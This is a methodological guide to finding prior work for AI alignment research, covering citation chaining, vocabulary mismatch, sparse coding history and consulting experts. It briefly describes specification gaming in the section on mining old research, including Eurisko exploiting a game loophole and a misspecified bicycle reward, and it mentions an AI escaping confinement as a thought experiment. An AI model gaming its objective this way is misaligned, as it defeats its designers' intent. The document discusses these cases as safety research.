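Wohlin's test question was whether a company can predict a software project's effort as accurately from other companies' records as from its own. He looked for papers published between 1995 and 2005.

| Stage | Candidates | Papers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Starting search | 13 | 3 |
| Round 1 | 25 | 7 |
| Round 2 | 223 | 1 |
| Round 3 | 33 | 0 |

He kept 11 of the 294 candidates, or 3.7%. He rejected most of the others quickly, and in round 2 he read only 12 abstracts. But judging strictly by title would have lost five of the eleven papers, which is a good reason to check how other authors describe a paper before rejecting it.

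He found the same papers as the earlier teams with roughly the same effort. He looked closely at 38 papers, while they had looked at 24 and 38.

Round 2 was a poor use of time. It would take about 80 minutes, at 15 seconds a title and two minutes an abstract, and it produced only one paper. The earlier reviews had already noted that this paper should not have been in their results because of its type of analysis. All ten papers that belonged had turned up among the first 38 candidates.

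This was an easy case, so newcomers may need more than one round in their own searches. The eleven papers cite one another so heavily that a searcher could have started from any of them and reached all the others. Wohlin had also read the earlier work some months before and remembered roughly how many papers to expect.

The wider evidence is mixed. Wohlin describes a 2009 study by Skoglund and Runeson, whose reference-based method reduced the number of irrelevant results in technical reviews without missing too many relevant papers. The method did badly when the topic was broad or the search terms were general. Chaining should therefore suit a narrow question about one debate protocol better than a broad one such as how to make AI systems honest.

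Greenhalgh and Peacock (2005) audited where the sources for a review of complex evidence had come from. According to Wohlin, they concluded that searching to a fixed protocol is not necessarily the most efficient method, even across many databases. They found chaining best for sources in obscure journals, and some sources came from browsing library shelves or asking colleagues. The value of personal contacts varies a lot. *Searching and synthesising 'grey literature' and 'grey information' in public health*, which covers material published outside journals, mentions one review in which key informants supplied 70% of the items and another in which they added little.

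Chaining doesn't replace keyword searches. Kitchenham and colleagues looked for relevant studies by hand and found 20, then repeated the work with an automated database search and found 33 more. Their first search had found at most 38% of what existed. Chaining has its own gaps, so Wohlin recommends combining methods. In an earlier project on software teams in different countries, chaining led him and a colleague to a paper that their database search had missed because its authors wrote "cross-continent".

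### From AI debate to argumentation

*AI safety via debate* is a good test of citation chaining because it cites no argumentation research, so a searcher has to find that research another way.

In the backward search, only one of the 33 titles looks promising, a 2017 paper about learning to evaluate dialogue responses. Reading the text around the citation is enough to rule it out in seconds. Irving and colleagues cite it for the point that even judging how good a chatbot's conversation is can be difficult, which is unrelated to rules of argument. The backward half of round 1 therefore adds no papers.

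Following citations forward leads to different fields. The paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues leads to complexity theory, as does *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), whose references include a 1977 paper on probabilistic computation and a 1991 paper on communication complexity. Chaining does reach decades-old work here, but in a field that Irving and colleagues already knew. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* cites research on mechanism design, the part of economics that studies how to choose rules so that self-interested people produce a good outcome.

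Another citation path looks ideal but doesn't lead to argumentation theory. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (Sukovic and Radanovic, 2024) extends the debate game to a series of decisions, using sepsis treatment as its example. Two "argumentative agents" take turns revealing facts about a patient, each in support of a different treatment, and a model of a human judge picks the better-justified one. A newcomer scanning abstracts for anything about argument would pick out this paper, but its related-work section covers debate between AI systems, reward design and explainable AI, and names no argumentation theory.

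Kovařík and Carey do draw on other fields, although their title mentions only truth-telling and debate. They note that researchers in logic, computer science and law have studied persuasion and argumentation extensively. They cite Henry Prakken's 2006 article "Formal systems for persuasion dialogue" for a language particularly suited to their purposes, and take from it the idea of "effect rules", which specify how each new statement changes what a debater is committed to. These rules would help in debates where a system makes a broad claim early and has to stay consistent with it.

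Kovařík and Carey were less interested in the large literature that followed a 1995 paper by Phan Minh Dung. Dung treated arguments as abstract points that attack one another and asked which of them a reasonable person could accept together. Kovařík and Carey said they set this literature aside because it focuses on reasoning in which people can retract claims, and because it takes the language and structure of the arguments as given, whereas they wanted to connect arguments to a model of the world.

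The remaining step is to search backward from Prakken's article. *Alignment Gaps*, the 2024 forum post that criticised debate researchers for overlooking this field, recommends papers from 1997, 2000, 2002, 2003 and 2005 on argumentation protocols and dialogues. Prakken's article appeared a year after the last of these, and Kovařík and Carey call it an introduction, so its reference list is the obvious place to look for them. The post also recommends the work of four researchers by name, including Prakken, so the searcher can look through their work if some of the papers are missing from the list.

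The route takes three rounds, one forward to 2019, one backward to 2006, and one backward again to the work of 1997 to 2005. A searcher who stopped after round 1, as the software example seems to recommend, would miss everything before 2019. Reading the related-work section of each paper that survives screening takes a few minutes and largely solves this problem. Here it would have turned up Prakken's name during round 1. It therefore seems sensible to stop chaining within one's own field when a round adds little, but to follow any reference that leads outside it.

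The searcher still has to open the right paper. Suppose 400 papers cite *AI safety via debate* and two of them discuss argumentation theory. Someone who read the related-work sections of 20 chosen at random would have about a 10% chance of finding either. In practice the odds are better, because a newcomer interested in the theory of debate would probably open an early paper on it, though one interested in training language models to debate might not.

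Irving and colleagues could not have followed this citation chain, because it includes a paper that responds to theirs. In 2018 they would have needed a keyword search or a colleague who knew the field.

*Alignment Gaps* gives three options for researchers who find relevant earlier work: mention it, explain why it doesn't apply, or use it (or show what problem it fails to solve). Kovařík and Carey did a little of each. Newcomers should still check any judgement about whether earlier work applies against their own question. A theory of retracting claims is of little use under the rules of Irving and colleagues, which don't let a debater switch arguments, but it could be the most useful part of the literature for somebody who wants to let debaters correct honest mistakes. *Alignment Gaps* admits to a bias towards argumentation, so its enthusiasm also calls for some caution.

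### Counting shared citations

Two papers can be related even if neither cites the other. Bibliographic coupling is the number of references two papers share. Co-citation is the number of later papers that cite both. In Wohlin's set of eleven papers, two from 2004 cite the same five others, so their coupling within the set is five. Seven of the eleven cite both a 1999 comparison of cost models and its 2000 replication, so that pair's co-citation count is seven.

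The two measures suit papers of different ages. A paper's reference list is complete when it appears, so coupling works even for a preprint from last week. Co-citation works only after later papers have cited both. It can also link two old papers whose authors had never heard of each other.

Both measures depend on a citation index, a database that records which papers cite which, such as Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar or OpenAlex. Graph tools such as Connected Papers use the two measures to map the literature around a paper the user supplies, placing similar papers close together. The map saves a lot of clicking and often turns up a closely related paper that ordinary chaining would take two rounds to reach.

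These tools would probably not have helped much with the debate example. Only seven of the references in *AI safety via debate* are old enough for Prakken to have cited them in 2006. They concern the game of Go, counting prime numbers, biases in human reasoning, and a thought experiment about an AI system trying to talk its way out of confinement. Prakken's article on formal systems of persuasion probably cites none of them, so the coupling is almost certainly zero. The co-citation count is at least one, because Kovařík and Carey cite both papers, but a map limited to a few dozen papers will usually show pairs that many people have cited together.

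### The pull towards popular papers

Ordinary chaining has a similar bias, since more routes lead to a paper that many others cite. Two of Wohlin's eleven papers date from 1999. Eight of the other ten cite one of them, but only four cite the other, which he describes as the first study published and thinks may have deserved more citations. Another of the eleven has no citations from the rest, and he found it only by following citations forward.

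The bias reinforces itself because people tend to cite what they find, and each new citation gives the next searcher another route to the same paper. Starting with much-cited papers is still reasonable, as they are easy to find and many later papers mention them. In later rounds, a low citation count is a bad reason to reject a paper, since one that connects two fields may have few readers in either. Sorting the citing papers by date helps a little because it brings up recent work that nobody has had time to cite.

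### Blog posts

Alignment researchers often cite forum posts, so a searcher can find these by reading reference lists. Kovařík and Carey cite three Alignment Forum posts. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) cites at least two, including one from 2020 on "obfuscated arguments", a known difficulty with debate. A newcomer who kept only journal and conference papers, as Wohlin did in his test, would exclude these posts.

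Finding later works that cite a post is harder. Citation indexes mostly cover papers, so a post may have no entry and no list of works that cite it. Indexes also usually don't count links inside posts as citations. Even when a paper cites a post, a program may fail to recognise the post. For example, *Debate is efficient with your time* and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* both cite a 2020 progress report by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano. They give different web addresses for it, and one address lacks the code that identifies the post.

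This gap hides the shortest route to argumentation research. *Alignment Gaps* links from debate to the older papers, so a reader can reach them in one click instead of three rounds. But it cites five of those papers only by linked years, without authors or titles, so a citation index is unlikely to pick them up. A reader has to search the forum itself for "debate" or check which later posts mention one they already know.

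### Fields that never cite each other

If no paper cites across two fields, citation chaining can't get from one to the other. Wohlin calls such groups of papers independent clusters. The stopping rule can't detect a missing cluster, because a search that stays inside one cluster ends the same way as a complete search, with fewer new papers in each round and finally none. When the same references keep coming back, the searcher may have found most of the literature or only one group's share of it. Wohlin recommends searching again with synonyms if the number of new papers doesn't fall, but the number can fall even when a cluster is missing.

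Total separation is probably rare, because neighbouring fields share textbooks. Kovařík and Carey cite Shoham and Leyton-Brown's 2008 textbook on multi-agent systems, as do Sukovic and Radanovic. Many argumentation researchers also work on multi-agent systems, so there is probably a citation path between debate and argumentation through that book. Hardly anyone would follow it, since a standard textbook can have thousands of citing papers, and few of them would have anything to do with debate.

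Searchers need to screen papers for relevance to keep the work manageable. If every paper had 30 references and 100 citing papers, following all of them for three rounds would mean looking at up to 130^3, or about 2.2 million, papers. Screening reduces this to a few hundred, but it also removes the general works that connect distant fields.

Searchers can avoid this by including a paper from the other field in the starting set, which is why Wohlin wants every community represented there. A searcher in 2018 who started with both Prakken's article and *AI safety via debate* could have reached the older dialogue research in one backward step. But they would have needed to know or guess a phrase such as "persuasion dialogue" to find Prakken's article.

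## How do you search for work written in another vocabulary?

Another field's phrase is hard to guess because people rarely agree on what to call things. When two groups use different words for the same idea, a problem called vocabulary mismatch, a search in one group's words misses the other group's papers. In *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987) studied the words people chose spontaneously in five domains, including cooking recipes and corrections to a typed page. In every domain, two people had less than a 20% chance of favouring the same term.

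Expertise doesn't seem to make people choose the same words. The same group had asked cooks to index 188 recipes. Two experts indexing for other experts chose the same main keyword about 11% of the time, while two novices indexing for novices did so 32% of the time. So a newcomer who learns one specialist's name for a topic may still miss what other specialists have written about it.

Professional searchers also choose different terms for the same question. Bates (1996), in *Human, Database, and Domain Factors in Content Indexing and Access*, describes a study in which pairs of experienced searchers wrote queries for the same question. The two queries were identical in only 1.5% of 800 comparisons, and in 56% of comparisons they shared a quarter of their terms or fewer. Bates also ran a small test on AltaVista, wording one question about freedom of speech on the internet in four ways, such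 as "free speech" with "cyberspace" and "First Amendment" with "Web". The four top-ten lists had no entry in common. Modern search engines are better at matching related words, so the same test would probably give less extreme results today.

Bates thinks searchers seldom notice the problem because almost any sensible query returns something. Someone with 300 results has more than they want to read and no reason to suspect that thousands of other papers use a different word.

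### How much do extra terms help?

Furnas and colleagues wanted computer systems to recognise many names for each thing. In their simulations and tests, this raised success rates three- to fivefold. Gomez, Lochbaum and Landauer (1990) also found, in two experiments, that searchers did much better when each item had many more names. Newcomers can put more names in their queries, since they can't add them to other people's papers.

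Suppose each search term has a 20% chance of being the one an author used. If the terms are independent, searching five gives about a 67% chance that at least one matches (1 − 0.8^5), and searching ten gives about 89%. The 20% is only a rough estimate, since a full-text search also finds papers that mention a term in passing.

Real synonyms do worse because they aren't independent. Suppose half of the relevant papers come from the searcher's own field, where each term has a 40% chance of matching, and half come from a field that uses none of the terms. The average chance per term is still 20%, but a search with five terms finds 92% of the first half and none of the second, or 46% overall. Adding more terms from the searcher's own field can't raise the total above 50%.

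The Furnas group calculated that, for recipes, three different keywords would match another person's choice about 45% of the time, compared with 18% for one keyword. They warned that the calculation probably wouldn't hold if one person produced all three, because the first word may influence the next. For example, someone who starts with "superposition" may go on to "polysemanticity" and "feature interference", all terms from the same few years of reading. The estimate is more realistic if the words come from different people.

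When librarians needed high recall, according to Bates, they went through several subject thesauri and entered every relevant term they found, including terms the database did not use. For topics that came up often, they saved the list, which they called a "hedge", and reused it. A newcomer can keep similar lists in a text file.

### Fish oil and cold fingers

Sometimes neither field knows that the other has anything to offer. Don Swanson called the result "undiscovered public knowledge" in a 1986 *Library Quarterly* article. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* explains the phrase as published knowledge that goes unnoticed because researchers in separate fields are unaware of one another.

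Swanson's best-known example concerns Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood flow to the fingers and toes drops sharply in the cold. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a tool for finding such connections, sets out the steps. A search for Raynaud's turned up a few reports that patients had unusually viscous blood and stiff red blood cells. Swanson then searched for articles about those blood properties whose titles did not mention Raynaud's. Some of these reported that dietary fish oil made blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. Together, the two sets of papers implied that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, a connection nobody had recognised. Swanson later also linked magnesium to migraine.

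The example is useful to a newcomer because of the term the two fields shared. Researchers on Raynaud's and researchers on fish oil had different names for their subjects, but both measured blood viscosity and called it that. Names for topics vary a lot between fields, while names for measurements and mathematical operations vary less. If searching for a topic finds nothing, it is worth searching for what the project measures or computes.

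Citation chaining would not have found the connection, because the two literatures were "bibliographically noninteractive" (Spasser, 1997, *The enacted fate of undiscovered public knowledge*).

*The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification* lists several forms of undiscovered knowledge, including a hidden refutation or qualification of a hypothesis, a conclusion that nobody has drawn from published premises, and many weak pieces of evidence that add up. The hidden qualification probably matters most for a prior-work check. The NLP researchers' warnings about probes were a hidden qualification for people who started with recent interpretability papers.

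### Restating the question

A searcher can restate the question without the field's jargon, list the disciplines that would have encountered it, collect their terms from textbooks and surveys, and then search again with those terms.

Suppose a newcomer has worked through a tutorial on sparse autoencoders. The encoder in a sparse autoencoder picks, in a single step, the few features needed to rebuild a language model's internal activity. The newcomer suspects that one step is too crude and wants to build an encoder that revises its choice over several. Searching for "sparse autoencoder" and "encoder" brings up many papers, nearly all from 2023 or later.

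The newcomer restates the question by writing down what goes in, what should come out and what makes the problem hard, without using "feature", "superposition" or "language model". For example, a chemist or an audio engineer could understand this version: "We have many lists of numbers. Each may be a sum of a few patterns from a large unknown collection. How do we find the patterns, and how do we tell quickly which ones are in a given list?"

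A restatement can easily leave out too much. "How do we find structure in data?" also has no jargon, but it describes most of statistics. The restatement should keep the part that the project would change, which here is the last clause, about telling quickly which patterns are present.

The newcomer first lists other disciplines that had data like this, preferably before language models existed. Engineers who compress images want to store a picture as a few patterns. Neuroscientists ask how the brain represents a scene with few active cells. Statisticians often have to pick a few explanatory variables from thousands. Ten minutes is enough for a first list, and it doesn't matter if some entries turn up nothing useful.

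A textbook's index and the opening pages of a survey are good places to collect another field's terms, because authors often give alternative names there. Surveys from the newcomer's own field may also contain borrowed terms. For example, Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, write that superposition creates an "overcomplete linear basis". "Overcomplete" is a signal-processing term for a set with more patterns than dimensions. A 1997 article by the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field has almost the same phrase in its title, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*.

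A short translation list keeps the terms together and can serve as a hedge:

| In interpretability | In the older work |
|---|---|
| Feature direction | Atom, basis function |
| Decoder weights | Dictionary |
| Feature activation | Coefficient |
| Encoding | Sparse inference, pursuit |
| Training a sparse autoencoder | Dictionary learning, sparse coding (close relatives) |

You can check whether a translation is right by comparing the mathematics. In a toy model that Bereska and Gavves describe, a long list of features x, mostly zeros, is compressed into a shorter list h by the rule h = Wx. Each column of W is the direction that stands for one feature. Dictionary learning uses the same equation, but starts with many examples of h and tries to recover both W and x.

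The newcomer searches again, first for the older terms alone and then for pairs of old and new terms, such as "sparse coding" with "language model". Searching for pairs is a good way to find papers by people who know both literatures, and those papers are good places to start citation chaining. When judging an unfamiliar paper, the newcomer should focus less on its subject than on how its question compares with the restated one, since a paper about photographs of trees may be what the project needs.

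A researcher studying AI debate can restate the question as how to set rules for two parties who argue for opposite answers before a judge with little time. That wording suggests searching in law and the philosophy of argument.

Sparse autoencoders are an easier case than debate. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), by Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, has "dictionary learning" in its subtitle, so the researchers who popularized the method knew where it came from. A newcomer who starts from a tutorial and other people's code may not know this.

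### What the older work settled

In 1996 Olshausen and Field published a paper in *Nature* on how the brain might represent what the eyes see. They cut photographs of natural scenes into small patches and described each patch as a weighted sum of learned patterns. In today's notation, with x for a patch, D for the dictionary of patterns and a for the weights, a common version of the problem is to choose D and a so as to minimise

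‖x − Da‖² + λ Σ|aᵢ|

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second penalises large weights, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Olshausen and Field tried several penalties of this kind. The learned patterns looked like short edges at particular positions and angles, though the program wasn't designed to look for edges. Many cells in the first visual area of the brain also respond to edges like these.

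Early sparse autoencoders for language models minimised nearly the same quantity. The main difference is how they find a. Olshausen and Field ran a fresh optimisation for every patch, which is slow. An autoencoder instead multiplies x by a matrix, adds a constant and sets negative values to zero. This takes one step but may not find the best a.

In *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding* (2010), Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun trained a network to approximate the slow optimisation in a small, fixed number of steps. They had the newcomer's idea thirteen years before sparse autoencoders became popular in interpretability.

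The older literature also has theorems about when the answer is unique. David Donoho and Michael Elad proved one in 2003 for a known dictionary whose patterns all have length one. Let μ be the largest overlap between any two patterns, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for identical. If fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 patterns add up to x, then every other combination that gives x needs more patterns. With μ = 0.1 the limit is 5.5, so the guarantee covers up to five patterns. Sparse autoencoders often have dozens of features active at once, so researchers can't rely on this theorem to claim that their features are the only possible ones. It is a worst-case result, though, and methods often succeed well beyond its limit.

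### What it left open for language models

All of this assumes that the data are sums of a few patterns, which Bereska and Gavves present as still a hypothesis for language models. They note that research on superposition has often relied on simplified models. They also discuss the possibility that a network's features don't match concepts people would recognise, in which case a researcher could recover the right dictionary and still not understand it.

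Olshausen and Field could compare their patterns with decades of neuroscientists' recordings from visual cells. Interpretability researchers have no independent record of a language model's features. They can ask people or other models whether a feature seems meaningful, but a feature can seem meaningful without affecting the model's answers.

A bigger gap is that safety researchers want to know whether changing a feature changes a language model's behaviour in the way the feature's label suggests, and the early sparse coding work doesn't answer this. Those researchers had no reason to ask what would happen if they changed a pattern in a photograph, because a photograph doesn't compute anything with its patterns, as a language model does with its internal activity. Their work is still useful as a source of algorithms for studying the question.

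The paired search also turns up recent work. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Charles O'Neill and colleagues used signal-processing theory to prove that the usual one-step encoder can't always find the right sparse answer, even when it is possible to find. They also compared it with more elaborate encoders, including on language models, and reported that the elaborate ones gave more interpretable features. "Amortisation" is another borrowed word, which statisticians use when a network learns to give quick answers instead of running a new optimisation each time.

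So most of the planned project has already been done. The newcomer could still ask whether features from a multi-step encoder better predict the effects of changing them.

### Writing the related-work survey

A related-work survey can be much shorter than the Stanford assignment's full section of prose. A table comparing the closest papers with the planned project is quicker to write and makes gaps easier to see. Here is one for the revised project:

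| Paper | Question | Method | Result | Difference from the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olshausen and Field, 1996 | Can a sparse code explain how visual cells respond? | Optimise the weights separately for each image patch | Learned patterns resemble those cells' preferred edges | Images; no model whose behaviour could change |
| Gregor and LeCun, 2010 | Can a network find sparse codes quickly? | Train a few steps to imitate the full optimisation | Good approximations at much lower cost | Same kind of encoder, but not for language models |
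| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | Can dictionary learning find understandable features in a language model? | One-step sparse autoencoder on a one-layer model | Thousands of features, most of them understandable to people | One-step encoder only |
| O'Neill and colleagues, 2024 | Does the one-step encoder lose accuracy? | Proof, then comparison with stronger encoders | It does, and stronger encoders gave more interpretable features | Compares encoders, but does not centre on predicting the effects of changes |

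Below the table, the researcher writes one sentence on what is new: "We test whether features from a multi-step encoder predict the effects of changing them better than features from a one-step encoder do." The researcher isn't claiming to have invented the encoder, and a reader can tell which result would count against the project.

Newcomers should fill in the "question" column in their own words, even for papers full of unfamiliar terms, because they can copy a phrase from the abstract without understanding it. *Related Works Search*, a Pomona College course assignment, includes a reading method that helps. Students first skip the abstract and read the opening sentence of every paragraph. They then think of two or three questions for the author and summarise the paper in one to three sentences. Finally, they read the abstract and compare it with their summary. The assignment also has them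 look for metrics and datasets they could use.

The last column can give a reason to stop a project. If a cell is empty, the paper has already answered the question. If it contains only "newer model" or "more data", the newcomer should be able to explain why that might change the result. Sometimes it could, and then the project is a replication and should be described as one in the survey.

Changing the project also means searching again, because the table was built around encoders and the new question is about the effects of changing features. Other people study those effects under names such as "steering" and "causal intervention". The difference in the last row is the most likely to be ruled out by another hour of searching.

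### Mining old research for safety results

The searches described so far start with a question. A forum post written soon after ChatGPT's release proposed starting with the literature instead, going systematically through technical AI research for results that matter to safety but weren't produced for that purpose.

Its main example was Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that won the US championship of a role-playing game in 1981 and 1982 by exploiting a loophole in the rules. Alignment researchers now call this specification gaming, which means meeting a stated goal in a way its designer didn't intend. Other examples included a 1998 paper on learning to ride a bicycle, in which a badly specified reward led to unwanted behaviour, and a 1986 paper on learning from data that change over time. A keyword search for "AI safety" probably wouldn't find any of them.

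The argument for doing this systematically was mostly about the relative sizes of the two fields. The author guessed that fewer than 400 people worked full time on AI safety research, whereas almost 16,000 had submitted papers to a single machine learning conference in 2019. The author considered hiring experts, which seemed impractical, and crowdsourcing, which might bring in many bad tips, but preferred to start with a language model that would read papers, explain how they might be relevant to safety and learn from researchers' feedback. One worry was that such models had little grasp of complex ideas, but this is much less of an obstacle now. Another was that the feedback could teach a model to ignore whole classes of results whose importance the researchers had missed. The author also did not settle how anyone would know whether the system worked.

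Results from medical research suggest caution, because a search through indirect connections can return too many candidates to check. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* tested whether a program could rediscover Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's by ranking everything indirectly connected to Raynaud's. Fish oil came 1,025th when the program counted shared connections and 1,512th under a more refined measure. At five minutes per candidate, a person would need about 85 hours to reach fish oil on the first list. The test was harder than Swanson's own task, since he had not searched in this open-ended way.

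Better filtering helps a lot. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* used only medical records from before 1986 and began with 1,852 linking concepts. A trained classifier and a filter by type of concept cut these to 47. Fish oil then rose from 141st to 80th under one ranking rule and from 128th to 45th under another. Reading 45 candidates would take less than four hours. But the researchers knew they were looking for fish oil, and someone mining old AI papers wouldn't know whether to stop at the 45th candidate or the 1,000th. Older AI papers also lack anything as thorough as the standard subject headings that indexers assign to medical articles.

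A newcomer can choose one safety problem and restate it in plain words. For specification gaming, the question might be "When does a program earn a high score in a way its designer didn't want?" People who worked on game-playing programs, evolutionary algorithms and automatic control probably all met that problem, and each group's textbooks will have words for it.

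## When should a newcomer ask an expert, and which one?

Textbooks are slow to search if you don't know which chapter you need, and someone who works in the field can often name it at once. The best time to ask is usually after an hour or two of searching but before committing to the project. A newcomer who asks earlier will mostly hear about papers that a search engine would have found, and one who asks much later may be too far into the project to change much.

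### What experts know that an index doesn't

A citation index is little help to a newcomer who has an idea but no search term or paper to start from. A specialist can hear the idea in plain words and supply the term. It also helps to ask what else people call the idea, since specialists don't all use the same term.

Experts also know about failures that nobody published. Researchers who try an idea for three weeks and then drop it seldom write it up. Neel Nanda thinks people often strain to find a positive result because they believe nothing else is worth sharing. He would much rather read a well-analysed negative result than a poorly supported positive one. The Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal, says it would like more negative results, including failed attempts to formalise an idea when the researcher can explain why they failed. For now, the easiest way to learn about a failed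 attempt is to ask someone who made it.

Experts can also judge which of several similar papers matters. For example, the newcomer who wanted to build a multi-step encoder for sparse autoencoders can't tell from a table of the closest papers whether Nanda's warning about fads applies to the project. The warning doesn't extend to meaningfully different approaches to dictionary learning or changes aimed at a conceptual flaw in current methods. Someone who has trained many sparse autoencoders could probably give an opinion, with a reason, in five minutes.

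### The mentor and other alignment researchers

The newcomer's mentor is the obvious person to ask first, because the mentor already knows the project. When Nanda started supervising, he was very surprised at how much difference a weekly check-in made. One benefit is that a mentor can press someone to abandon a direction that isn't working. Nanda also recommends that mentees repeat the mentor's points back in their own words and ask for corrections. The newcomer can do the same with prior work by bringing the closest paper found that week, explaining in a minute how the project differs from it, and letting the mentor object.

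Nanda warns that many mentors are not great researchers, or have research taste that doesn't suit mechanistic interpretability. Even a very good mentor may not know about work in other fields. The mentor often chose the topic and taught the newcomer its vocabulary, so the two are likely to have missed the same papers.

Another alignment researcher, preferably from a different group, can fill some of these gaps. They may remember a forum post or know that a colleague tried the same experiment last year. But a whole field can overlook relevant work. For about two decades, philosophers have debated evolutionary debunking arguments, which hold that we should doubt our moral beliefs because evolution shaped them to help our ancestors survive, whether or not they were true. Dale and Saad report in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that the literature on the alignment problem had not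 discussed these arguments. A newcomer studying what might lead an AI system to revise its values drastically would want to know about them, but might not have learned of them even by asking ten alignment researchers.

Law is a less clear-cut case. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, write that alignment has "generally overlooked" law as a source of knowledge about how AI systems should act and how to make them comply. They have some interest in making this gap look large. The 17 authors also include Stephen Casper and others who work on AI safety, so a newcomer who happened to ask one of them would have heard about law. What a newcomer learns depends a good deal on which expert they ask.

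Geoffrey Irving's work shows that even researchers who want outside help may look for it in a familiar field. He had already drawn on psychology for *AI safety via debate* when he co-wrote *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which called for experiments on how people interact with alignment methods. The 2019 paper emphasised uncertainties about human rationality, emotion and biases, which are again questions for psychologists. The request was reasonable because debate depends on human judges, but a psychologist might not have mentioned argumentation dialogues.

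Irving made a broader appeal in October 2025, when he was chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute. According to *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, a write-up of his talk mainly by Edmund Lau, alignment has received only a few thousand person-years of work, most of it on a handful of approaches, so economists, physicists or complexity theorists might see something that people in the field have missed. He wants alignment researchers to describe their problems in the terms of other disciplines and to say what each version leaves out.

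### When an outside specialist is worth the trouble

A specialist from another field is most useful when the restated question still makes sense to them. An argumentation researcher, for example, can help with a question about rules for two people arguing before a judge. Nobody outside machine learning is likely to know why one component of a particular language model responds to dates, so the newcomer should ask a colleague about that. An outside specialist can also help a newcomer who has found the right field but not the right paper, for example when a search returns 40 plausible titles and the newcomer can't follow the abstracts.

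The length of the project also matters. Suppose it takes an hour to find a suitable specialist and write to them, one in four replies, and those who reply recognise 80% of projects that repeat work in their field. One message then catches 20% of such repeats. If a repeat wastes half the project, as in the earlier estimates, a message about a 480-hour fellowship project saves an average of 48 hours when the project is a repeat. Writing therefore saves more time than it takes if more than about 2% of such projects are repeats. For a 25-hour sprint, the threshold is 40%. These inputs are guesses too, but they suggest that writing to outside specialists is worthwhile mainly for long projects.

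People who trained in another field and now work on alignment are often a good compromise, because they know both vocabularies. The Alignment Journal's boards include Vince Conitzer, who did foundational work in computational social choice, and Andrew Saxe, a theoretical neuroscientist. UK AISI's Alignment Project has a longer list. In its first funding round, it chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications, and their fields include mathematics, learning theory and economics. A doctoral student or postdoc on one of these projects may have more time to answer than a well-known professor.

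### Writing to a stranger

Nanda prefers an introduction from a mutual contact, but thinks even a cold email can work very well. He receives a lot of them and finds many ineffective. His advice is for people seeking a mentor, who need to show they can do research, ideally with something they have published online. Someone who wants only one pointer is asking for much less, and mainly has to show they have already looked.

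Suppose a newcomer wants to change the rules of AI debate so that debaters can correct honest mistakes. They might write this to an argumentation researcher:

> Two people argue for opposite answers to a question before a judge who has little time. I am looking for rules that let an honest debater take back a mistake but stop a dishonest one from endlessly changing their story. The closest papers I have found are *AI safety via debate* (2018), where changing position counts as losing, and *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). Has your field studied this under another name? One search term or paper would be enough.

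The specialist doesn't need to know what alignment is to answer this question. A two-word reply, "persuasion dialogue", would be enough to lead the newcomer to Henry Prakken's 2006 article and the older work behind it. Because the newcomer names the two papers, the specialist won't recommend them and can see that the newcomer has so far read only about AI systems.

A weaker message would say that the newcomer is working on scalable oversight and would love to hear any thoughts. The specialist would have to look up the term, guess what the newcomer wants and decide how much to write, so most people would probably put off replying.

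If nobody replies after a week or two, the newcomer can try one other person. Silence isn't evidence about whether the work exists, so the newcomer shouldn't count it as a null result and should keep searching while waiting.

### Public drafts and peer review

A draft can reach experts the newcomer would never have thought to ask. Nanda suggests that people who find publishing intimidating start with a private document for a few friends or collaborators. He thinks mentors' feedback is often most useful on a bullet-point outline, before the newcomer writes the prose. Forums also accept unfinished work. *Announcing Draft Amnesty Week (October 13-19)*, for example, describes a week the Effective Altruism Forum set aside for it.

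Public drafts have two weaknesses as a check on prior work. The Alignment Journal's founders complain that forum feedback is very uneven and that only the most popular posts tend to get deep expert review. Most forum readers also share the newcomer's vocabulary, so they may not know what another field calls the same idea. Putting the other field's term in the title might help a little, since a specialist could then find the draft by searching.

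Peer reviewers have agreed to read the paper, but they may not know the relevant older work. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which publishes the papers from a yearly conference, explains that a single deadline forces organisers to assign all reviewers at once, so they end up choosing by "availability, not necessarily expertise". The journal is now moving to year-round submissions, partly so that editors can match reviewers to topics.

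*The Alignment Journal* (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026) is trying something similar for alignment, and announced in October that it was open for submissions. It plans to include reviewers from neighbouring disciplines. Authors can suggest reviewers, though editors will typically invite at most one of them, and other researchers can nominate themselves. An author who has borrowed from argumentation theory could suggest an argumentation researcher who, if invited, would be paid for a careful reading. Under one proposed scale, a standard review of a 20-page paper would earn $600 if it arrived a week early. By default, the journal will publish reviewers' names once it accepts a paper.

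One reviewer of each accepted paper also writes a public summary, which should cover how the paper relates to earlier work. The organisers had tried this in the Proceedings of ILIAD (2025), a publication for alignment papers from a conference series. One of those papers showed that very wide neural networks with random weights have nearly independent outputs if each neuron applies a nonlinear function that averages zero over normally distributed inputs. The abstract presented this as something the paper had established. The reviewer wrote that existing theory already described the distribution of signals inside such networks, and called the new result useful but "a fairly straightforward extension of known results".

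The authors accepted this summary, which appeared alongside their own abstract. The organisers had worried that authors and reviewers would fight over these summaries, but there was very little conflict. The example shows that a reviewer can tell readers how much of a result is new, but not that a reviewer can help authors who missed a literature, because nothing in the summary suggests that these authors didn't know the older theory. A better test of this would be a paper whose authors changed their claims or experiments after a reviewer named earlier work.

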